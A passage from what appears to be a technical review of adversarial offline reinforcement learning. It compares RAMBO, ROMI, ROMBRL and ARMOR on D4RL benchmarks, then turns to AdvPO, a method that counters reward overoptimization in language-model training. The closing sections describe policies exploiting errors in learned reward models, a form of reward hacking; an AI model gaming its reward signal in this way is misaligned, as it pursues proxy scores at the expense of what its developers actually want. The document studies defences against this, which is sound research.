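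Those conditions are still substantial. Nobody can check that a class of neural networks contains the true dynamics, and the policy must solve the maximin problem exactly. The bound is also loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, while the factor (1 − γ)⁻² is 10,000. Even if c and C were both 1 and the logarithm were 20, it would take more than 200,000 transitions to bring the bound below 100. For a large neural network, the logarithm would be far greater.

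Uehara and Sun also give a second version of the theorem with a constraint that is easier to compute, which limits how far a candidate's likelihood on the dataset may fall below the maximum. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, state that two lemmas in the proof of this version are incorrect. They prove a different bound, for a constraint on KL divergence. The statistical part of their bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times in the original theorem.

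### The model gradient

The theory leaves open how to find the worst model in the set. *RAMBO-RL* does so approximately, by gradient descent on the model's parameters. The method, Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline RL (RAMBO), treats the dynamics model as if it were a second policy whose "actions" are the next state s′ and the reward r. The gradient of the policy's return with respect to the model's parameters is then

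average of [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)] · ∇ log T̂(s′, r | s, a)

where the average runs over transitions that the current policy generates in the current model. The bracket compares one simulated outcome with the average outcome of the same action. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to outcomes worth 8 and 2, so that Q is 5. The bracket is +3 for the good outcome and −3 for the bad one. A step down the gradient makes the good outcome less likely and the bad one more likely.

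With this gradient alone, the model could make everything look terrible, so RAMBO combines it with the usual likelihood term. The model minimizes

loss = λ · V(π) − average over the dataset of log T̂(s′, r | s, a)

In this loss, λ weights the adversarial term, not an uncertainty estimate. When λ is small, the likelihood term dominates on recorded transitions, so the model keeps fitting the data. Elsewhere the likelihood term is absent, and the adversarial term can lower the model's predictions.

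The loss departs from the theory in two ways. It measures fit by likelihood instead of total variation distance, which brings it close to the version of the theorem that Chen and colleagues dispute. It also weights the two terms by a fixed λ chosen by hand, whereas an exact solution would adjust that weight during training until the model just met the constraint ξ.

Training proceeds as follows:

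1. Fit seven neural networks to the dataset by maximum likelihood and keep the five that predict held-out transitions best.
2. Simulate short rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states, using the current policy and a randomly chosen network.
3. Take 1,000 gradient steps on the policy and its value function, with half of each batch drawn from the dataset and half from recent rollouts.
4. Take 1,000 gradient steps on the networks to minimize the loss above.
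5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 2,000 iterations in all.

RAMBO therefore still has an ensemble, but never computes its disagreement.

A small example from *RAMBO-RL* shows the intended effect. Actions range from −1 to 1, but the dataset covers only those between −0.3 and 0.3, of which 0.3 is the best. An ordinary model, extrapolating from this data, predicts that an action near 1 is best, so a policy trained in it chooses that action. After 15 iterations of RAMBO, the model still fits the recorded actions but predicts poor outcomes for all others, and the policy chooses about 0.3.

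RAMBO becomes pessimistic gradually. In a second example, its values for actions not covered by the data were too high after five iterations and had come down after fifty. The gradual change helped the policy. COMBO, an earlier method that lowers the values of simulated actions from the start, created local peaks where the policy could get stuck, and its average reward was 1.41, compared with 1.49 for RAMBO. But the delay also means that the lower bound does not hold throughout training. Until the model has adapted to the policy, the policy trains on overestimates much as it would without any defence.

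### Results on the benchmarks

The RAMBO paper tests the method on D4RL datasets for three MuJoCo-simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with four datasets per robot. "Random" data comes from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while the medium policy was learning, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data. Expert performance on all twelve datasets would give a total score of about 1,200.

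RAMBO's total score was 826.2, ahead of 773.0 for MOReL, 769.7 for COMBO and 413.4 for MOPO. Without adversarial updates, its total fell to 694.4. RAMBO did worst relative to other methods on medium-expert data, where its three scores totalled 245.3, compared with 307.0 for CQL, which learns pessimistic values without an environment model.

The developers also tested RAMBO on AntMaze, a set of six tasks in which a four-legged robot must get through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. RAMBO's total score was 67.0 with adversarial updates and 45.8 without, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Implicit Q-learning, which doesn't use an environment model, scored 378.0. The developers suggest that policies trained in learned models may act too aggressively and run into the walls.

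Despite the drop from 826.2 to 694.4, the detailed results suggest that adversarial training does not help on every dataset. For each dataset, the developers reported the best of three settings: two-step rollouts with λ = 0.0003, five-step rollouts with λ = 0.0003, and five-step rollouts with λ = 0. The last setting, which has no adversarial training, scored best on four of the twelve MuJoCo datasets. The table shows scores for five-step rollouts, first without adversarial updates and then with them.

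| Dataset | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.0 → 38.2 | 15.1 → 21.3 | 11.5 → 0.2 |
| Medium | 75.5 → 77.6 | 47.5 → 92.8 | 86.9 → 76.8 |
| Medium-replay | 64.7 → 68.9 | 36.7 → 93.5 | 85.0 → 62.1 |
| Medium-expert | 92.9 → 93.7 | 77.6 → 83.3 | 50.8 → 31.7 |

Adversarial updates raised the total score by 114 points on Hopper and about 5 on HalfCheetah, but lowered it by about 63 on Walker2d. Each dataset's score is an average of only five runs, and some varied widely: on Walker2d medium-expert, the standard deviations exceeded or nearly equalled the averages. Still, Hopper's medium and medium-replay datasets gained about 102 points between them, while the other ten datasets together lost about 46.

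On Walker2d, the learned values sometimes became unstable as well. Late in training on the medium-replay data, the average estimated value plus its variance was 259 without adversarial updates and 4.3 million with them, so the adversarial model had not kept the values down. RAMBO's rollouts of two to five steps also expose it to the edge-of-reach problem, which may have contributed to the instability.

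RAMBO without adversarial updates already scores 281 points more than MOPO, so much of the full method's lead must come from something other than those updates. As with the penalty methods, a high benchmark total is weak evidence that the defence stopped the policy from exploiting the model.

### How much the adversarial term does

In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined RAMBO's very small λ by training RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with λ at 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1. Up to 0.005, neither the estimated values nor the scores changed much. At 0.05 and 0.1, the estimated values diverged to large negative numbers and performance collapsed. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

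If this is right, RAMBO has almost no useful range of λ, because a small λ barely affects the model and a larger one makes training fail. RAMBO lowered the values of uncovered actions in an illustration that used λ = 0.03, a hundred times the benchmark setting, so the illustration is weak evidence of what the adversarial term did in the benchmark runs.

The finding is hard to reconcile with RAMBO's own results on Hopper, where raising λ from 0 to 0.0003 nearly doubled one score. Qiao and colleagues used a different implementation and trained for a million steps, half as many as RAMBO's developers. A slow adversarial model might have had too little time to make a difference. Neither paper resolves the conflict, and the benefit of such small adversarial updates may depend on implementation details.

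The divergence at larger λ has a clearer explanation. The constraint doesn't directly restrict predictions for uncovered actions, so the worst model can make their values as low as its outputs permit. Uehara and Sun assume rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps every return at or above 0. RAMBO's networks predict rewards and states from a normal distribution, which has no lower bound. Qiao and colleagues add that the model gradient steers predictions toward regions where values fall steeply, and that a fixed λ controls this effect poorly.

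### ROMI: limiting how pessimistic the model can be

The replacement that Qiao and colleagues propose, ROMI, puts an explicit limit on the pessimism. For each recorded transition from s to s′, it considers all states within a distance ξ of s′ and finds the lowest value among them. In practice it samples ten nearby states and takes the minimum. The model should then predict a next state with about that value:

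value loss = average over the dataset of [V(predicted next state) − min V(states within ξ of s′)]²

If s′ has a value of 50 and the worst nearby state has a value of 46, the target is 46. A larger ξ lowers the target, but the target is always the value of a state near one the robot actually reached, so it cannot diverge as RAMBO's values did.

The paper derives this rule from a limit on the average distance between the fitted and the adversarial predictions. The rule itself limits each distance separately, which is stricter because an average limit would let the model move a few predictions a long way. ROMI is therefore less pessimistic than it would be under the average limit.

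A model trained only on this value loss could predict a state with the right value but the wrong position and speed, and the error would grow over a rollout. ROMI therefore trains the model only by likelihood, weighting each recorded transition between 0.5 and 2. A second network sets the weights to reduce the value loss, giving more weight to transitions that make the model suitably pessimistic. In tests on two datasets, models trained this way predicted states more accurately than models trained directly on the value loss, and led to better policies.

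ROMI was much more stable. Qiao and colleagues varied ξ from 0.01 to 10 on a HalfCheetah dataset without a collapse, and larger settings gave steadily lower estimated values. The totals below come from their comparison, except the AntMaze result for the penalty method MOBILE, which they copied from earlier work. The NeoRL benchmark uses narrower datasets collected with more cautious policies.

| Benchmark | RAMBO | MOBILE | ROMI |
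|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL MuJoCo, 12 datasets | 804.1 | 857.7 | 953.5 |
| NeoRL, 9 datasets | 382.8 | 456.4 | 472.2 |
| D4RL AntMaze, 6 datasets | 94.6 | 173.4 | 186.5 |

The gains were largest where RAMBO had been weak. On Walker2d medium-expert, the score rose from 73.7 to 113.3. MOBILE might have done better with more training, since its developers trained it for three million steps and this comparison stopped at one million. ROMI takes about a quarter more time per epoch than RAMBO.

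ROMI's stability comes with a potential weakness to second-order exploitation. RAMBO aims its pessimism at inputs missing from the dataset, while ROMI applies mild pessimism to recorded transitions and relies on its networks to generalize it to other inputs. Under the ROMI paper's bound, the learned value can exceed the true one by up to γε₁/(1 − γ), where ε₁ is the largest error in that generalization over the simulated states and actions. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 could produce an overestimate of 99. ROMI does not measure ε₁, and optimizing the policy for high values can steer it toward states and actions where the generalization error is large.

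### ROMBRL: a policy that anticipates the model's response

Chen and colleagues argue that RAMBO's weakness is its alternating updates. Each policy update treats the model as fixed, although the model is about to change in response, and this procedure is not guaranteed to converge. The rollouts stored from earlier models also go out of date. Their method, ROMBRL, treats training as a Stackelberg game in which the policy, as leader, moves first and takes into account the best response of the model, the follower.

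If θ stands for the policy's parameters, φ for the model's and J for the return, the policy follows

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ · ∂J/∂φ

RAMBO uses only the first term. The second term estimates how the worst-case model φ* will shift when the policy changes. ROMBRL also learns λ, which in its formulation weights the constraint, so the penalty grows while the model is too far from the data. ROMBRL updates the model fastest, λ more slowly, and the policy slowest.

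The second term vanishes, by a standard result in optimization, once the model has solved its constrained problem exactly and the solution is unique. The term can therefore improve training only while the model lags behind the policy or when the weight on the constraint is wrong. Consistent with this, in an experiment on Walker2d medium, adding the second term with a fixed λ improved the return only slightly over alternating updates, while also learning λ improved it substantially.

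On nine standard D4RL datasets, ROMBRL averaged 92.8, compared with 82.7 for RAMBO and 95.9 for MOBILE. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements at test time, ROMBRL's average barely changed, while RAMBO's fell by about 20% and MOBILE's by about 11%. RAMBO also did much worse than ROMBRL on three simulated nuclear fusion control tasks, although RAMBO's results varied greatly between runs.

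These noise tests measure whether a policy copes with an environment that has changed since the data were recorded. They do not measure whether it exploits the learned model, and a policy could resist one failure without resisting the other. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared robust algorithms, including RAMBO and ROMBRL, with standard ones under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust algorithms did better on average, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The type of change an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

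### Whether the target disappears

RAMBO's developers present the absence of an uncertainty estimate as an advantage, since such estimates can be unreliable for neural networks. There is indeed no number u for the policy to push down. But the maximin objective still contains an implicit one. Let V̂(π) be the return of a policy in the fitted model and define

u(π) = V̂(π) − min V_T(π)

Here u(π) is the amount by which the worst acceptable model lowers the policy's return from the fitted model's estimate, V̂(π). The maximin objective is then V̂(π) − u(π), the familiar penalized score with a penalty weight of 1. It overstates the true return exactly when the fitted model overestimates that return by more than u(π). Ni and colleagues similarly treat reward penalties and adversarial models as versions of one worst-case problem, with different sets of plausible environments.

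The implicit penalty is nevertheless harder to exploit than ensemble disagreement. Five networks trained with different seeds are five samples from all the models that fit the data, and they may all happen to rate action B highly. Adversarial training instead searches for a model that fits the data and rates B low, and an exact search will find one if the model class contains it. The search also continues as the policy changes, so it can target a region it initially overlooked once the policy starts to go there.

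The policy can still exploit the model if the set of plausible models wrongly excludes the true environment. Errors in the data can cause this. Suppose a faulty sensor had recorded a payoff of 10 for B in 1% of the records, when the true payoff was 2. The constraint would keep B's worth above 9, and the policy would choose B because the data appeared to justify it. The theorem rules this case out by assuming that the records come from the true environment.

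The model class can also exclude too much. If a network's structure ties its prediction for B to its prediction for A, the adversarial model cannot lower its prediction for B without fitting the records of A less well. The same structure might also have made the ensemble members agree on B. When the tie reflects a real regularity, it lets the policy generalize safely. Uehara and Sun show that suitable structure can keep the coefficient C finite even for a policy that visits states absent from the dataset. If the tie is wrong, however, the lower bound fails, and the policy can exploit the error without the constraint detecting it.

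Finally, the size of the set now carries the judgement that an uncertainty estimate used to make. A ξ that is too small, or a λ too weak to move the model, has the same effect as an estimate that is too low. Setting either too high has the opposite cost, since a policy trained on uniformly dismal predictions may end up worse than the one that collected the data. (ARMOR deals with this by comparing the policy with a fixed reference inside the same adversarial model.)

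In the main experiments, developers chose settings by testing the resulting policies in the real simulator. RAMBO's reported scores come from the best of three settings for each dataset, and Qiao and colleagues chose ξ from four values by performance. When RAMBO's developers instead selected settings by how low and stable the estimated values were, the MuJoCo total fell from 826.2 to 785.5 and the AntMaze total from 67.0 to 37.8. Repeated trials also take a lot of computation. One RAMBO run took 24 to 30 hours on half a graphics processor, and the main evaluation took about 150 processor-days. Developers want to avoid trying out several candidate policies in the applications where offline learning is most attractive, such as medicine.

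## ARMOR: protecting performance relative to a reference policy

Trying out candidate policies is less risky if none of them can do worse than the policy already in use. RAMBO does not guarantee this, because its adversarial model lowers the learner's return without considering how well the existing policy would do. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposes ARMOR, a method that aims to provide this guarantee. Its adversarial model minimizes the learner's advantage over a fixed reference policy, such as a hand-written driving rule or a heuristic for diagnosis.

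### Pessimism about the difference

ARMOR builds on relative pessimism, an idea that Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ATAC, has no environment model. It trains a value function to make the learner look worse than the behaviour policy, which is the policy that collected the data. ARMOR extends the comparison to any reference policy π_ref, including one whose actions never appear in the dataset. It solves

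choose π to maximize min [V_M(π) − V_M(π_ref)], with the minimum over all M in the set M_α

where V_M(π) is the return of π in model M. Each model predicts rewards as well as next states, and its fitting loss is

E(M) = sum over the dataset of [−log P_M(s′|s, a) + (R_M(s, a) − r)² / V_max²]

where P_M and R_M are the model's predictions for the next state and the reward, and V_max is the highest possible return. The set M_α contains every model whose loss is within α of the lowest achievable. If the reward term is ignored, α = 3 admits any model that makes the recorded transitions at least about a twentieth as probable as the best-fitting model does.

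Let D(π) be the minimum in the objective, that is, the improvement over the reference that π achieves even in the least favourable model. The safety proof takes three steps:

1. D(π_ref) = 0, because the reference has no advantage over itself in any model.
2. The learned policy π̂ has the highest D of all candidates, and the reference is one of them, so D(π̂) ≥ 0.
3. If the true environment is in M_α, the true improvement V(π̂) − V(π_ref) is at least D(π̂), and therefore at least 0.

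The proof doesn't require the dataset to cover any policy, including the reference, and it holds for every α large enough to keep the true environment in the set. Cheng and colleagues call this property robust policy improvement, meaning that the learned policy is no worse than the baseline over a range of settings that the developer knows in advance. In one of their tests, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for values of its pessimism parameter from 0.01 to 10, while a method based on absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow band. A developer can therefore start from a safe setting and tune the method on the real system. But a larger α puts more models in the set, which makes it harder for any new policy to beat the reference in all of them. If α is too large, the learner falls back on copying the reference.

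Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) stated the same kind of objective earlier, with the same short proof, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. One of their examples shows why both policies must be evaluated in the same model. Both policies pass through a state worth either −10 or +10, depending on the model, and the new policy earns 1 more elsewhere. A common safety test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, +10, and rejects the new policy, even though it earns 1 more than the baseline in either model. An error that raises both returns equally cancels out, so the learned policy can gain only from errors that favour it over the reference.

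### The five-cell example

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle and can move left or right. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1.0. The dataset comes from a policy that always goes left, while the reference policy always goes right, so the data doesn't show whether the reference performs well.

Two models that fit the data are enough to show the mechanism. Moving right leads to the rewarding cell in the first model, which is the true environment, but something blocks the way in the second. The undiscounted returns are as follows.

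| Policy | Right end reachable | Right end blocked | Lowest return | Lowest advantage over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Go right | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute pessimism, as in RAMBO, compares the lowest returns and chooses left. ARMOR compares the lowest advantages and chooses right, because going left would lose 0.9 if the reference were correct. The learner therefore copies the reference where the data give no information.

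However, ARMOR would make the same choice if the right end really were blocked. The learned policy would then earn 0, the same as the reference, even though the data show that going left earns 0.1. The guarantee only keeps the learned policy from performing worse than the reference, so the policy can still repeat the reference's mistakes.

### The absolute guarantee

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on how far ARMOR can fall short of any other policy π†. With α set to a suitable multiple of log(|M|/δ), where |M| is the number of candidate models, with probability at least 1 − δ,

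V(π†) − V(π̂) ≤ c · (√C(π†) + √C(π_ref)) · V_max/(1 − γ) · √(log(|M|/δ) / n)

The coefficient C measures coverage much as it does in Uehara and Sun's theorem, but here it also includes errors in the reward. The dataset must now cover both π†, the policy ARMOR is to compete with, and the reference policy. This is because the loss is at most the amount by which some model in the set underestimates the advantage of π† over the reference, and an error in either policy's return can cause that underestimate.

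If the reference is the behaviour policy, C(π_ref) is 1 and the bound is almost the same as Uehara and Sun's. In the five-cell example, the reference visits cells absent from the data, so C(π_ref) can be infinite, and then only the floor remains. Like Uehara and Sun's theorem, both guarantees assume that the model class contains the true environment.

### The practical algorithm

ARMOR's implementation uses one neural network as the environment model, whereas RAMBO uses an ensemble. Two further networks, the critics, estimate the learner's value function. The model and the critics together form the adversary, which minimizes

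loss = average of [f(s, π(s)) − f(s, π_ref(s))] + β · (Bellman error + λ · fitting error)

where f is a critic. The first term makes the critics rate the learner's actions below the reference's. The Bellman error is the mismatch between a critic's value for an action and the model's predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Since both networks can reduce this mismatch, the model learns to predict outcomes that justify the critics' pessimism. The fitting error keeps the model consistent with the data. A small β leaves the adversary freer to be pessimistic, and λ sets how closely the model must fit the data.

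Training proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the model to the dataset for 100,000 steps and give the policy and critics a preliminary round of training.
2. Draw states and actions from the dataset and from earlier simulations, and let the model predict what follows.
3. Update the model and critics to reduce the loss above.
4. Update the policy to raise its advantage over the reference according to one critic, with a learning rate a thousand times lower than the adversary's.
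5. Extend simulated runs of both the learner and the reference by one step, restarting from recorded states once the runs reach full episode length.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for a million iterations in all.

Full-length rollouts should reduce the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues found in methods with short rollouts, although Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test this. Training ARMOR took 6 to 7 hours on one graphics processor, about half the processor time RAMBO needed.

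With λ = 0, the model does not have to fit the data. It can then predict a lower return for the learner than for the reference whenever the two behave differently, so the learner does best by imitating the reference. On three expert datasets, this version scored 111.6, 108.1 and 93.9, within a point of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions.

### Results without an outside reference

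For the standard benchmarks, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a behaviour-cloned policy as the reference. The table gives scores on nine D4RL datasets. The second column of scores is for a version whose model is trained without the Bellman error and so is not adversarial, though its critics still are. The RAMBO and ATAC scores come from those methods' own papers.

| Dataset | ARMOR | ARMOR, non-adversarial model | RAMBO | ATAC |
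|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 101.4 | 100.4 | 92.8 | 85.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 97.1 | 82.7 | 96.6 | 102.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 103.4 | 100.1 | 83.3 | 111.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 90.7 | 91.0 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 85.6 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 112.2 | 110.5 | 68.3 | 114.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 54.2 | 56.3 | 77.6 | 53.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 50.5 | 49.5 | 68.9 | 48.0 |
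| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Total | 788.6 | 762.3 | 753.1 | 792.4 |

ARMOR's total score is 35.5 points higher than RAMBO's, but its lead on the Walker2d medium-expert dataset alone is 43.9 points. RAMBO did much better on two of the HalfCheetah datasets, which Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest may be due to its larger computing budget. ATAC, which uses no environment model, scored slightly higher than both.

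Training the model adversarially added 26.3 points, most of them on the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay datasets. The non-adversarial version has no guarantee, and its developers were surprised at how well it performed. They conjecture that the pessimistic critics compensated for the model's errors. If so, we can learn little from these scores about how well the adversarial model itself guards against exploitation.

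Another reason for caution is that a policy can score well on D4RL without having learned much from the predicted rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained ATAC and other offline methods on dozens of datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. The resulting policies often still did well. Pessimism keeps a policy close to the data, and in many datasets the recordings end early when the robot fails, so a policy that stays close to the data keeps the robot upright. Li and colleagues prove that ARMOR, MOPO and MOReL belong to the class of algorithms prone to this effect, although their experiments did not include those three.

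### Results with an expert reference

To test the performance floor, Bhardwaj and colleagues cloned a near-expert reference policy from separate expert data, then trained ARMOR on 14 weaker datasets. Six came from the three simulated robots and eight from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand. The reference often chose actions that were not in ARMOR's training data.

ARMOR was no worse than the reference on any of the 14 datasets and better on 5. The gain over learning without the expert was large on some hand tasks. With a cloned policy as reference, ARMOR scored only 1.9 at hammering and 6.3 at opening a door from human demonstrations.

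The count of 14 is less conclusive than it sounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted a policy as no worse if its confidence interval overlapped the reference's. A policy whose average is lower can pass that test, and the more its runs vary, the easier passing becomes. (For the five strict improvements, the intervals had to be separate, which is a much harder test.)

The result also depended on how the learner started. In the main test, the learned policy added a correction to the reference's action, so small corrections kept it close to the reference. In a variant, the learner started as a clone of the reference, trained on the states in the weaker dataset. The performance floor held on the Hopper, Walker2d and hammer datasets, but performance on others could fall far below the reference. The theorem sets no condition on the starting policy, so these failures suggest that training did not solve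 the maximin problem.

### How the floor can fail

Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak. In the five-cell example, suppose the adversary finds only the model in which the right end is blocked. Going left then seems to beat the reference by 0.1, so the learner goes left and does 0.9 worse than the reference. Second-order exploitation can thus return in ARMOR when the learner finds a policy whose weakness the adversary has not yet discovered. The policy's low learning rate gives the adversary time to respond but doesn't guarantee that it will find the right model.

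Petrik and colleagues prove that finding that model is NP-hard, even for a fixed policy, when the set of models limits the prediction error separately for each state and action. With absolute pessimism and the same kind of set, the adversary can choose the worst outcome at each state independently, and the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. Under relative pessimism, an outcome that lowers the learner's performance may also lower the reference's, so the choices interact. Petrik and colleagues make the problem tractable by assuming that predictions for the reference's actions are exact. This is reasonable when the reference collected the data, but ARMOR is also meant for references that did not.

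A poor reference is a separate problem, because ARMOR can do at least as well as the reference and still score low. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a reference cloned from random data, which scored 1.2 on Hopper medium. ARMOR's best score over ten settings of β was 40.8 with this reference, compared with 101.4 when the reference was a clone of the dataset's own policy. On HalfCheetah medium, ARMOR's corresponding scores were 1.2 and 54.2. With a hand-made reference that chose at random between the lowest and highest recorded action, ARMOR reached 19.1 on HalfCheetah. ARMOR mostly beat these poor references, as the theory predicts, but fell far short of what the data allowed. The absolute guarantee does not rule this out, since it is weak when the dataset covers the reference badly.

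ARMOR cannot guarantee an improvement over some reference policies. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022), an earlier theoretical paper on the method, shows that this is true of any reference that is optimal in some model in the set. No other policy outperforms the reference in that model, so the guaranteed improvement cannot exceed zero. The set always includes the best-fitting model. ARMOR therefore cannot guarantee an improvement over a policy trained to optimality in that model without any safeguard, even if the policy exploits the model's errors.

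The policy that absolute pessimism selects is also unimprovable in this sense, and so is ARMOR's own output. Rerunning ARMOR with its output as the new reference therefore guarantees no further improvement. Xie and colleagues conclude that choosing a reference amounts to choosing the goal of learning. When missing data leave several models plausible, different goals favour different policies. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a review of the theory, gives an example with two options. Maximizing the worst-case return selects one of them, but choosing between them at random halves the worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best option).

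### Comparisons with MORAL

Later work offers little direct evidence on ARMOR. Chen and colleagues left it out of their tests of ROMBRL, but *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, MORAL, with both. MORAL trains 100 dynamics models and leaves them fixed. At each simulated step, it draws ten candidate next states from them and continues from the one with the second-lowest value. It also subtracts an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's. MORAL has no reference policy, so it doesn't provide a performance floor.

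On the nine datasets in the table above, MORAL scored a total of 866.4, against 788.6 for ARMOR and 753.1 for RAMBO. It beat ARMOR on eight datasets and lost on Walker2d medium-replay, 77.5 to 85.6. But Cao and colleagues reran only one competitor, PMDB, and copied the other scores from published papers. So differences in code, training time and tuning may account for part of the gap.

Their separate comparison on three expert datasets, where MORAL averaged 111.6 and ARMOR 104.5, is weaker still. The ARMOR scores they list are identical to those of the λ = 0 version, which only imitates its reference. The comparison therefore shows that MORAL can beat imitation on expert data, but not how ARMOR would perform with its normal settings.

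Cao and colleagues' own ablation is more informative. Over 12 datasets, MORAL's average score fell from 80.0 to 72.7 without the penalty and to 32.7 without the adversarial choice of next states. The adversarial choice evidently matters a great deal in this design, but it can only select from what the 100 models predict. If all of them overrate an action, even the second-lowest of ten candidates will be too high. ARMOR's adversary can instead change the model to produce a less favourable prediction.

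## Fitting the reward model pessimistically against the policy

The maximin idea applies to language model training if the adversary is the reward model. The policy learns to get high scores, while the reward model learns to give the policy's answers low scores and still fit the preference data. Since preference data determine only the differences between scores, the reward model could lower every score by the same amount and fit the data equally well. The methods below therefore subtract the score of some reference answers, much as ARMOR subtracts the return of its reference policy.

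### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, propose AdvPO, which lets the adversary change only one part of the reward model. Most of the network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numbers e(x, y), the features of its last layer. A final set of weights φ̂ turns the features into a score:

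r̂(x, y) = φ̂ · e(x, y)

Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining on large amounts of text produces features that generalize well, whereas the weights depend entirely on the limited preference data. They therefore estimate how precisely the data determine the weights:

u(x, y) = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + sum of e eᵀ over the training answers

Here λ is a constant that makes M invertible, I is the identity matrix and b sets the overall scale. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, whose entries in M are 10,000 and 25. An answer with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.01b, while one with features (0, 1), which resembles few training answers, has 0.2b. The method needs only one reward model, and developers can compute M⁻¹ in advance, so each estimate takes little compute.

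The formula comes from a theorem about infinitely wide networks. With high probability, the true reward differs from the prediction by at most u plus a constant that allows for errors in the features. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it doesn't affect which answers rank as more uncertain. But the constant is only a bound on the error, which can vary from answer to answer, and a policy can learn to produce answers where it is large and positive.

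### The worst weights for the policy

AdvPO's adversary may choose any weights φ in the confidence region

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

The region is narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in the others. The policy solves

choose π to maximize min [average φ · e(policy's answers) − average φ · e(reference answers)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the minimum over all φ in the region. This minimum has an exact formula. If g is the average features of the policy's answers minus those of the reference answers, the worst-case advantage is

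φ̂ · g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

ARMOR can fail when its adversary is too slow to find the right model, but here the worst weights follow directly from g.

The result is again a penalized score, except that the penalty applies to the policy's average features instead of to each answer. Suppose half of the policy's answers exceed the reference by 1 on the second feature above and the other half fall short by 1. Separate penalties would average 0.2b. AdvPO's penalty is zero, because any weights that overrate one half underrate the other half equally. Zhang and colleagues prove that their penalty never exceeds the average of the separate ones. It still gives a valid lower bound if the region contains the true weights and the features are adequate. The proof uses the last-layer uncertainty on both sides, so it doesn't show that AdvPO is less pessimistic than a penalty on ensemble variance. (The expression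 that Hahami and colleagues derive for combining ensemble scores also solves a worst-case problem, but separately for each answer.)

### How well the estimate tracked the error

To test the estimate, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from 13-billion-parameter gold models, with 30% of the labels randomly corrupted. They then ran PPO without a KL penalty on assistant dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts, recording samples every ten steps. On both tasks, the last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly comparable in total size, tracked the gap less well. On the summaries, the ensemble's uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help.

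The policy in this comparison had trained without an uncertainty penalty, as in the tests of environment models by Lu and colleagues. The AdvPO runs are a harder test because the policy trained against the uncertainty estimate. The gold reward eventually fell under PPO but stayed high under AdvPO, where the estimated uncertainty also remained stable. The stable uncertainty alone would be weak evidence, since AdvPO penalizes uncertainty, but the gold reward is direct evidence that the defence worked in these runs.

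Zhang and colleagues also trained on human preferences, this time with a KL penalty, and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

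| Opponent | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| Separate penalties, last-layer uncertainty | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| Separate penalties, ensemble of three | 43.0 to 30.5 | 77 to 20 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

Much of the gain on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by about as much as it beat PPO. When PPO also had reference answers, AdvPO's lead on 100 posts was small enough to be due to chance.

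The theorem doesn't supply a usable value of b, so Zhang and colleagues tried four values of b² between 1 and 15. They looked for a setting that gave a high reward on validation prompts and kept the estimated uncertainty from climbing. Checking the estimated uncertainty can't reveal an error that the estimate misses.

### Answers with the same features

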